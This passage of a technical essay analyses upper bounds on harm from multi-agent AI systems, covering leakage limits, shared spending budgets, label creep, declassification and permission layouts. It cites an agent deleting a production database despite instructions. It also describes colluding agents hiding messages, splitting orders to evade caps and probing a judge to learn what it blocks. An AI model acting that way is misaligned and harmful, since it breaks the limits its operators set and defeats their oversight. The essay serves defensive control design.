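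*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2022) extends the limit from the attacker's chance of success to the attacker's gain. The expected gain grows by at most the same factor, provided that the gain is never negative and depends only on the probability the attacker gave to the right answer. This excludes attackers who lose something by guessing wrong. For example, if a right guess about a 50-50 fact earns $1,000 and a wrong one loses $1,000, the expected gain is zero without a leak and $1,000 with one leaked bit, so no factor can limit the increase.

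### Whether the argument is only about compression

Schroeder de Witt considers the objection that he has only described data compression, because shared knowledge gives the agents a codebook and capacity limits already hold for any code. He agrees, but replies that the real concern is how the agents choose what to send, because they can choose it for the damage it will do.

This reply is fair, but it makes the claim modest. The old limits on bits are still correct, and the mistake is to assume that a few bits can cause only a little harm. An analyst who asked what the most damaging use of 40,000 bits would be would avoid that mistake whether or not the agents were strategic. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that work on quantitative information flow already weighs leaks by their value to an attacker, and he presents his paper as a reinterpretation of confinement, not a new theory of communication.

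The paper contains no experiments. It cites others' evidence that language models can hide messages and coordinate without talking. For the crucial step, in which agents use a small channel to send the most damaging fact, it relies on coordination games like those of Aharon and colleagues. Forecasting how often agents will do this would require better evidence, but setting an upper bound does not, because the diagnosis calculation requires only that Publisher could send those bits.

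Schroeder de Witt also expects the problem to grow as AI improves. More capable agents would coordinate better, while defenders would mainly get better at monitoring messages and reducing capacity, which may not reduce the harm. But defenders could also use better AI to build and check limits on what the agents can do.

### Limits on actions

The payment limit caps theft directly. Messages, codes and focal points can change which payments Payer and Approver request, but the payment system applies the same test to every request, so the two still cannot move more than $100,000 in a day.

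The limit has to apply to the group's total. If the company added a second payer with its own limit, the daily bound would double. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents, each limited to $50,000 per order, in a company willing to risk $250,000 a day. The agents all saw the same price alert, which made buying attractive to all of them at once without any need to plan together. Every order passed its own check, but the money at risk averaged 2.4 times the company's daily limit. With ten agents the individual limits were enough, but with 1,000 the money at risk was 48 times the daily limit.

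Mohammadi proposes a shared budget, kept by software that the agents do not control. It works like this:

1. Before an action takes effect, the software estimates how much of its cost the company could fail to recover.
2. It checks whether the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the whole company all have room for that amount.
3. If they do, it reserves the amount in all of them at once. If not, it refuses the action or refers it to someone with authority to make an exception.

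The budget kept losses within the limit in all 300 runs. When colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million by splitting it into small orders, only $459,000 went through, because the charge depends on the value of the orders, not their number. In a related result, Chen (2026) proves in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* that splitting an action does not reduce the total charge if all the parts fall within one accounting boundary. An agent that could spend from an account outside the boundary might still avoid the charge.

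Even in the simulation, losses could exceed the budget. The software counted 52% of each order's price against the budget, because the company would lose no more than that on 95% of orders. A $250,000 budget therefore allowed about $480,000 of orders, and the company would lose all of that if it could recover nothing. Losses exceeded the budget in 59% of runs when the event that set off the buying also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, and in 77% when the software wrongly treated the colluders' transfers as refundable.

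Charging the full price would soundly bound the money spent, but it would block more legitimate work. In a test that mixed refundable and final purchases, Mohammadi found that charging by type let through 1.8 times as much value as a full-price cap.

Software also has to enforce a limit; writing it in an agent's instructions is not enough. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an agent that deleted a production database in July 2025 after acknowledging an instruction not to touch it, and nothing in the software stopped the deletion. The paper suggests asking which test would fail if somebody removed the code that enforces a limit. It reports a flaw in its own software that this question would have revealed but that operators could not have seen from outside.

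### Delays and reversible actions

Lampson argues in *Retroactive Security* that the financial system is secure mainly because people can undo almost any transaction. The office company could hold each payment for three days so an accountant can cancel false ones. Up to $300,000 in false payments might then be waiting at once, but the company would lose nothing if the accountant caught them all in time. If the accountant might miss some, or sees only summaries that Approver wrote, the bound is still $100,000 a day.

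Stopping the agents after losses appear is less reliable than refusing an action in advance. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic responses when the agents' total use of a shared resource crosses a threshold, from slowing the agents down to pausing the whole system. Mohammadi simulated a cut-off that halted every agent once losses reached the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the cut-off detected them instantly, and at 2.2 times the limit when detection was delayed by as long as the rush of buying lasted.

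Some designs limit irreversible damage inside the company's own systems. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of anything an agent is about to overwrite or delete. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for an agent that defends computer networks, lets the agent end a suspicious session without approval but requires a person to approve wiping data or destroying a credential. An analyst can count a deletion as reversible only if the agents cannot also delete the saved copy.

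### Harms that these limits cannot contain

A thief who wants more money has to get another payment past the limit, but a blackmailer can use one leaked diagnosis for years without further help from the agents. Capping the number of messages does not prevent this, because the first message may contain the most damaging fact.

The nearest equivalent to a spending cap is a limit on how many secrets the agents can see. If software let Reader open only 50 records a day and the agents had no other source, they could leak the diagnoses of at most 50 more customers each day, however well they coordinated. Leaking all 40,000 would take at least 800 days. But Reader could open the politician's record first, so the company should also have software choose the records, based on which customers need help that day.

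Disclosure is also hard to fit into a budget. Mohammadi acknowledges that exposed data does not convert easily into money and may need its own budget. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) sorts agents' actions into seven classes, from read-only to external commitments, and checks them against a financial reserve. A company using these classes would have to be careful about which actions it counts as read-only, because a request to load a web page can carry stolen data in the URL.

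A cap is useless when a single action, such as deleting the only copy of a database or publishing instructions for a weapon, can do all the damage. The company then has to withhold permission for that action or require consent from someone the agents cannot deceive.

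## Tightening a bound that is too pessimistic to use

Suppose the office company can afford to lose $25,000 a day to theft. The $100,000 bound on Payer and Approver is sound, but it is too high to show that the company can afford to run them. To get a smaller upper bound, the company has to change the system or learn more about how its parts behave. Either way, the new bound depends on an assumption that the old one didn't.

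### A test of usefulness

A bound is useful if it is below the loss the company can tolerate, or if it helps the company choose between designs. The company might compare these four:

| Design | Upper bound on theft per day | Within $25,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Payer and Approver as they are | $100,000 | No |
| Payment limit cut from $5,000 to $2,500 | $50,000 | No |
| Second approver added, with every agent hostile | $100,000 | No |
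| Approver replaced by a program that allows $10,000 a day | $10,000 | Yes |

Comparing two upper bounds can mislead if one of them is loose. A design with a bound of $100,000 might have a true worst case of $20,000, which would make it safer than one that can actually lose $50,000. One design certainly has the smaller worst case if its upper bound is below a loss that someone has shown the other can suffer. In the imaginary trial, a security team got Payer and Approver to pay out $15,000 in a day. The program's bound is $10,000, so its worst case must be smaller than theirs, however loose the $100,000 bound is.

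The test also shows when to stop. Lowering the bound from $10,000 to $8,000 would take work and would not change the decision.

### One board for every agent

Suppose the company replaces the notebook with a message board that all four agents can read and write. If honest agents can be deceived, any one of the four can now mislead the other three. Before, Publisher could do no harm alone, but now it can trick Reader into posting the customer records and then mail them out. It can also trick Payer into preparing false payments that look genuine to Approver. The bound becomes 40,000 records and $100,000 a day for every agent and every coalition, so it no longer helps the company decide which agent to worry about.

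Removing a few links may not lower the bound. Where links run both ways and agents can be deceived into passing things on, a hostile agent can reach every other agent as long as some path remains. Twenty agents in a ring have 20 links, and twenty agents that are all linked to one another have 190, but the bound is the same for both. The bound falls only when the company cuts enough links to split the agents into separate groups.

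The office could have one board for Reader and Publisher and another for Payer and Approver:

| Agents that start the trouble | Bound with one board | Bound with two boards |
|---|---|---|
| Reader or Publisher | 40,000 records and $100,000 a day | 40,000 records |
| Payer or Approver | 40,000 records and $100,000 a day | $100,000 a day |
| One or more from each pair | 40,000 records and $100,000 a day | 40,000 records and $100,000 a day |

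The lower figures assume that no hidden channel connects the pairs, which the company would have to check with an inventory. They also don't apply to an attacker who can reach both pairs, such as a customer who is also a supplier. Separating the pairs makes some ordinary work harder too. A refund needs a customer's details and a payment, so a person or a simple program would have to carry the details from one pair to the other.

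Another remedy is to grant permissions only for the task at hand. If the company pays suppliers on four days a month and grants permission to approve payments only on those days, the bound for a 30-day month falls from $3 million to $400,000. The bound for each payment day is still $100,000.

Permissions that agents hold at different times can still combine. If Reader may open records only on Monday and Publisher may send mail only on Tuesday, Reader can leave the records on the board overnight for Publisher to mail out. The analyst can treat the two days separately only if software stops the agents from carrying data from one day to the next.

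The company also has to trust whatever decides which permissions a task needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a phone app's developer can list its permissions in advance, whereas users give an agent new tasks in ordinary language. Reliably turning those descriptions into formal rules is an unsolved problem, and the paper argues that any software that writes the rules needs formal verification. Until it is verified, a cautious analyst would assume that the software might grant the most dangerous permissions it can.

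### Components with known behaviour

An arrangement-only bound uses permissions alone and treats every component as hostile. Miller and Shapiro call a bound partially behavioural if it also uses what is known about how some components behave.

Suppose the company replaces Approver with a short program that approves a payment only if the payee is on a fixed list and the day's total stays within $10,000. Theft remains possible, because Payer can still lie about what a payment is for and a listed payee might be an accomplice. But the bound falls from $100,000 to $10,000 a day.

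A calculation from permissions alone would not show the improvement, because the program has the same permission to approve payments that Approver had. If the program were hostile, it could help Payer steal the full $100,000. The lower figure therefore assumes that the program is correct, that no payment bypasses it, and that no agent can alter the list or reset the total. The program must also withstand attack, since Payer might send it a malformed payment to try to trigger a bug.

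A programmer can check that a few lines of code enforce a rule for every possible input, but nobody can yet do this for a language model that has the same rule in its instructions.

If the company's genuine bills come to $60,000 on a typical day, the program will also require staff to approve most of them by hand. The analyst would then have to include those staff members' permissions in any bound on theft.

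Miller and Shapiro give an older example, which David Redell described in 1974. Alice wants to let Bob use a program called Carol, and to be able to withdraw his access later. She gives Bob access to a small program, a caretaker, which forwards his messages to Carol until Alice tells it to stop. The permissions alone don't rule out the caretaker giving Bob direct access to Carol, which Alice could never withdraw. The caretaker's code shows that it doesn't do this. Alice must also assume that Carol never gives Bob direct access to itself, so the tighter bound depends on the behaviour of both programs.

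Another of their examples is a data diode, which lets whole numbers pass in one direction and nothing in the other. Publisher could use one to send Reader the account number of a customer who has written in, and Reader could not reply through it. If the diode replaced every other listed channel between them, the bound on the records they could leak would fall from 40,000 to zero. The two agents would still look connected from their permissions alone. The bound of zero does not cover hidden channels.

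### Adding detail only where it matters

Spiessens (2007), in *Patterns of Safe Collaboration*, turns this kind of reasoning into a procedure. The analyst describes each component by what it may do, which includes everything that nobody can rule out with certainty. A solver then works out what could follow. The first description can be very crude, because the analyst adds detail only where the result is too pessimistic. Applied to theft in the office, the method might go like this:

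1. Assume that every component may do anything its permissions allow. The bound is $100,000 a day.
2. Look for a component that the theft cannot do without. No money moves without approval.
3. Replace "may approve any payment" with the narrower behaviour that the approval program's code allows.
4. Recalculate. The bound is now $10,000, which the company can tolerate, so nobody has to study Payer.

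The new bound is sound if the narrower description still covers everything the component can really do. Let *A* be the set of things it can really do, *M* the set in the crude description and *M*′ the set in the narrower one:

if *A* ⊆ *M*′ ⊆ *M*, then worst harm(*A*) ≤ worst harm(*M*′) ≤ worst harm(*M*)

Suppose a bug makes the program forget the day's total whenever it restarts. The program could then approve a second $10,000 after a restart. That behavior is in *A* but not in *M*′, so the bound of $10,000 may be false. The bound of $100,000 still holds, because under the crude description the program could approve anything.

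Spiessens also proves that many components can safely be treated as one, provided that the combined component may do whatever any of them may do. A company with 50 copies of Payer could describe them as a single component, although it would still have to add up their payment limits.

His method handles temporary permissions poorly because its models can add possible behaviour but cannot directly express that a component has stopped using a permission. For example, a caretaker that had cut Bob off would still count as forwarding his messages. Likewise, if the company withdrew a permission between payment days, the method would not lower the monthly bound on theft, and the analyst would need a separate argument to lower it.

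Spiessens's software, SCOLLAR, can also list ways to restrict the trusted components so that a given harm is prevented but specified work remains possible.

### Label creep

Labels on data can make a bound very low, but doing so blocks ordinary work. In *APPA* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do with data, the label on an agent's work can become stricter with each new item the agent takes in, but it never relaxes. As agents share more data, strict labels spread until much of the system is restricted, which researchers call label creep.

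The order of the work affects how far labels spread. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls, one of which opens a customer record. All ten carry the strict label if that call comes first, but only one does if it comes last. The company can't always put such calls last, because other calls may need their results.

The route that data takes matters too. Suppose Reader has to send Payer a customer's address for a refund, but can reach Payer only through Publisher. Once Publisher forwards the address, it can no longer write to anyone outside, although its own work had nothing to do with the refund. If Reader had a direct link to Payer, Publisher could still write to people outside.

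In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied how much a company could gain from such choices. They built a simulator that contains no language models. Each agent has its own tools, and two-way links connect some of the agents. In most experiments, a task consists of 20 tool calls divided randomly among the agents, and some calls need the results of others.

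Certain calls introduce a strict label. An agent that makes one of these calls, or that receives or forwards the result, keeps the strict label from then on. Nothing in the simulator can relax a label. Gregory and colleagues compared these layouts:

- a mesh, in which every agent has a link to every other
- a ring
- a star, in which an extra agent at the centre passes everything on
- a hierarchy, with a supervisor and two managers above the agents that use tools
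- five random networks
- an ideal layout for each task, with only the links that the task needs.

They measured the cost to useful work as follows:

utility loss = calls that introduce a strict label or run under one ÷ all calls

If 12 of the 20 calls were in this state, the loss would be 60%. If the ideal layout would lose 55% on the same task, the remaining 5 percentage points would be excess loss, which a better layout could have avoided.

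### How layout affected the loss

The main experiment used five agents and 1,000 tasks, with ten million runs for each layout. With four sensitive calls per task, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. The mesh did as well as the ideal layout. The star does badly because all traffic goes through the central agent. Once that agent has forwarded one sensitive result, everything it forwards afterwards carries the strict label.

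Density is the share of all possible links that a network has. Across the nine fixed layouts, denser networks tended to lose less utility. The rank correlation between density and utility loss was as strong as −0.96, where −1 would mean that the densest layout lost least, the next densest second least, and so on. Loss also tended to rise with the average number of links separating two agents, with a correlation of 0.87 when there were ten sensitive calls. Both results make sense, because data that takes a shorter route passes through fewer agents that don't need it.

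Gregory and colleagues then varied the tasks and the agents:

- **Longer tasks.** With one sensitive call per task, increasing the total number of calls from 4 to 20 raised the excess loss in layouts that lacked some of the links the task needed.
- **More agents.** Going from 5 agents to 20 reduced the utility loss, because each agent saw less of the task. In the star, ring and hierarchy, however, the excess loss mostly grew.
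- **Grouping sensitive tools.** Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the loss in every layout compared with spreading them at random. The ideal layouts gained most, so the others fell further behind them.

Even the ideal layout lost utility. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a company cannot solve label creep through design alone and will also need a safe way to relax labels.

### The conflict between fewer labels and fewer links

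The links reduce label creep, but somebody has to monitor them. Gregory and colleagues use the number of links as a stand-in for how much work enforcement takes. A mesh of five agents has 10 links, and a mesh of 20 has 190.

As a compromise, they suggest a random network in which each possible link has a 30% chance of existing. It would have 70% fewer links than a mesh on average, and they report that it can perform nearly as well. The five-agent experiment only weakly supports this, because the researchers redrew each random network until it was connected, and the 30% network ended up with 7 of the 10 possible links. Three links, or 30%, would have been too few to connect five agents. A 70% reduction is more plausible with 20 agents, where 30% of the possible links would be 57.

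Removing some of the links between agents can leave an upper bound based on permissions unchanged and loosen one based on labels. If the network stays connected, hostile agents can still reach everyone, and labels spread further because data takes longer routes. It may be better to link agents densely within separate groups and not at all between them. Twenty agents in four groups of five would need 40 links, instead of the 190 needed to link every pair, and a hostile agent could reach only four others. Gregory and colleagues did not test divided networks, and dividing the network would work only if few tasks needed tools from more than one group.

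The simulation has other limits. Its agents never misunderstand a task, retry after a failure or fall for a hidden instruction. The tasks are random patterns of calls, not records of real work. The correlation of −0.96 has a sample size of only nine layouts, even though each was run ten million times.

The measure of loss also counts calls that run under a strict label, even if no rule would block them. For example, Payer could still prepare a refund with an internal label, because the refund does not send customer records outside. The figures therefore measure how far labels spread, and may greatly overstate how much work a company would lose.

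### Declassification

Declassification is an authorised lowering of a label. For example, the company may decide that Publisher can tell customers whether their orders have shipped, although that information comes from internal records. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents with limited permissions, cites earlier work that classifies declassification policies by what they release, who may release it, where and when. In the software, each release covers one sender, one recipient and the exact content, and works only once, so an agent cannot get a shipping notice approved and then change the text.

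Declassification usually raises the bound on leaks, because it opens a route that the labels had closed. Suppose Publisher may choose one of eight fixed notices for each customer on a list. Each choice carries at most three bits, so 200 notices a day carry at most 600 bits. This assumes that Publisher can't affect who receives the notices or when. Free text would carry up to 800,000 bits, so the fixed notices are far safer, but 600 bits could still reveal whether each of 600 customers has a certain disease. If an ordinary program chose each notice from the shipping records, Publisher couldn't use the choice to leak information.

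In Costa and colleagues' system, the planner can restrict an answer to yes or no, and each value's label records how much information the value can carry. A yes-or-no answer ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. A company that lets short answers through has to limit their number, because 1,000 yes-or-no answers can carry 1,000 bits.

They also discuss robust declassification, which allows secret data out only if trusted inputs led to the decision to send it. This prevents a customer from triggering a release with an instruction hidden in a record. It would not stop Reader and Publisher if they were hostile and working from trusted inputs, so it doesn't bound what those two could leak.

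Untrusted data needs a similar process before an agent can act on it. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose a value found in untrusted text, such as a file name or a date range. Trusted code puts the value into a standard form, checks it and releases it for one stated use. The model's explanation of why the value is acceptable remains untrusted. In the office, such code could take a supplier number and an amount from an invoice and check both against the purchase order. The rest of the invoice, including any message to Approver, would stay untrusted.

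### Regenerating an answer from fewer inputs

Having a model answer again from only the inputs that mattered can justify a less strict label on its answer. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for the population of New York. A search returns a trusted page with a figure of about 8.4 million and an untrusted page with a figure of about 8 million. The model could have answered from the trusted page alone, but the usual rule would mark its answer as untrusted because the search also returned an untrusted page.

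Their method works in four steps:

1. The model answers using everything it has.
2. Software measures how likely the model would have been to give that answer from only the inputs that a less strict label allows.
3. If the answer would be almost as likely, the model answers again using only those inputs.
4. The software discards the first answer and returns the second with the less strict label.

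The third step protects the data because the second answer comes from a model that has not read the excluded inputs. Step 2 can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to mislead it, but a mistake there may make the answer worse and cannot put excluded text into it. This assumes that the inputs were labeled correctly.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, which is now an old model. In one test, each of 64 questions about invented people came with 14 documents, and the method had to find every smallest set of documents that was enough to answer the question. It found exactly the right sets for 86% of the questions with both the small and the large version of the model. Prompting the model to name the documents that had influenced the answer gave the correct result only 2% of the time with the small version and 13% with the large one.

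On questions about news articles, the small version relaxed 57% of the labels it could have. But in 23% of the cases where it relaxed a label, it had excluded a source that the answer needed. A company could use the relaxed answers more freely, but it would have to expect some of them to be poor.

The search can be slow when there are many labels, because the number of combinations to test may grow exponentially with the number of documents. With two labels, such as public and internal, the only less strict label to try is public.

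The guarantee covers the content of the second answer, but not the decision to give it. Suppose software mails out the answer if the public inputs are enough and sends nothing if they are not. Reader could control whether anything is sent by writing an internal entry that changes the first answer. An outsider who sees whether a message arrives can then learn up to one bit per attempt, or up to 200 bits a day at 200 attempts, which the bound has to include. The company could avoid the leak by deciding in advance which inputs each task may use.

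*GIF* (2026) measures how much each input affects the output by looking at how the output responds to small changes in the input. In one of its examples, an address in a user's private notes had no effect on the answer, and GIF gave it a score of zero, while a method based on the model's attention gave it 9%. GIF's guarantee holds only near the input the model actually received, but an upper bound has to cover every secret the input might have contained, including very different ones. The measure can show which data needs a declassification rule, but a low score does not by itself limit how much could leak.

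### A model's judgement is not a guarantee

In FlowSeal, Shim and colleagues use a language model, which can understand what a message says, to decide what is safe to release. They argue that a model catches paraphrases that a search for fixed patterns would miss. That is a good reason to expect fewer leaks, but it doesn't limit how much information the remaining leaks could carry.

Even a perfect judge of single messages would miss a secret divided between two agents' messages, or a signal carried by the choice between two harmless newsletters.

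The judge's answers can leak information, so Shim and colleagues have it reply with one word and no explanation. But an agent that cannot open the records might still submit "this customer is in debt" for one customer after another and see which messages the judge blocks.

*Agent libOS* uses models more safely, because a model can veto a release or refer it to someone else but cannot allow anything the fixed rules forbid. If the model wrongly approves a message, the company is no worse off than with the rules alone. The bound calculated from those rules still holds, as long as it includes anything outsiders could learn from a refusal.

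Shim and colleagues claim that FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, also leaves enforcement to its language model. This appears to be a mistake, because Costa and colleagues describe ordinary code that checks the labels before each tool call and stops the call if it breaks a rule.

### Keeping a lower bound sound

An analyst can safely rule out an action if software outside the agents prevents it, or if a trusted component's code cannot perform it. A thousand tests in which the action never happened are not enough to rule it out. Raising the threshold θ in the least-autonomy screen until a warning disappears is not enough either, because the link behind the warning is still there.

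A bound can also fall because the analyst has stopped counting one kind of leak, such as what outsiders learn from an agent's choice of action. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of programs that use language models, warns that ignoring such leaks is most dangerous where data can easily become instructions and instructions data. An agent's choices can then leak information efficiently. A company that relies on explicit secrecy, which ignores these leaks, should add a separate limit on how much information the choices can reveal.

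Some changes to a system lower the bound without relying on the agents' good behaviour. Giving several agents noisy answers based on one shared figure limits what the agents can learn by comparing answers, and a cap on payments limits theft whatever the agents say to each other. An analyst who has several sound bounds on the same harm can use the lowest, as long as its assumptions hold.

But each new assumption could be wrong. If a bound depends on four assumptions and the company is 99% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 4%. The company should therefore keep the higher bound as well. If the approval program failed, Payer could steal $100,000 a day instead of $10,000. Cutting the payment limit to $1,250 would reduce the higher bound to the $25,000 the company can afford, but staff would then have to make every larger payment themselves.
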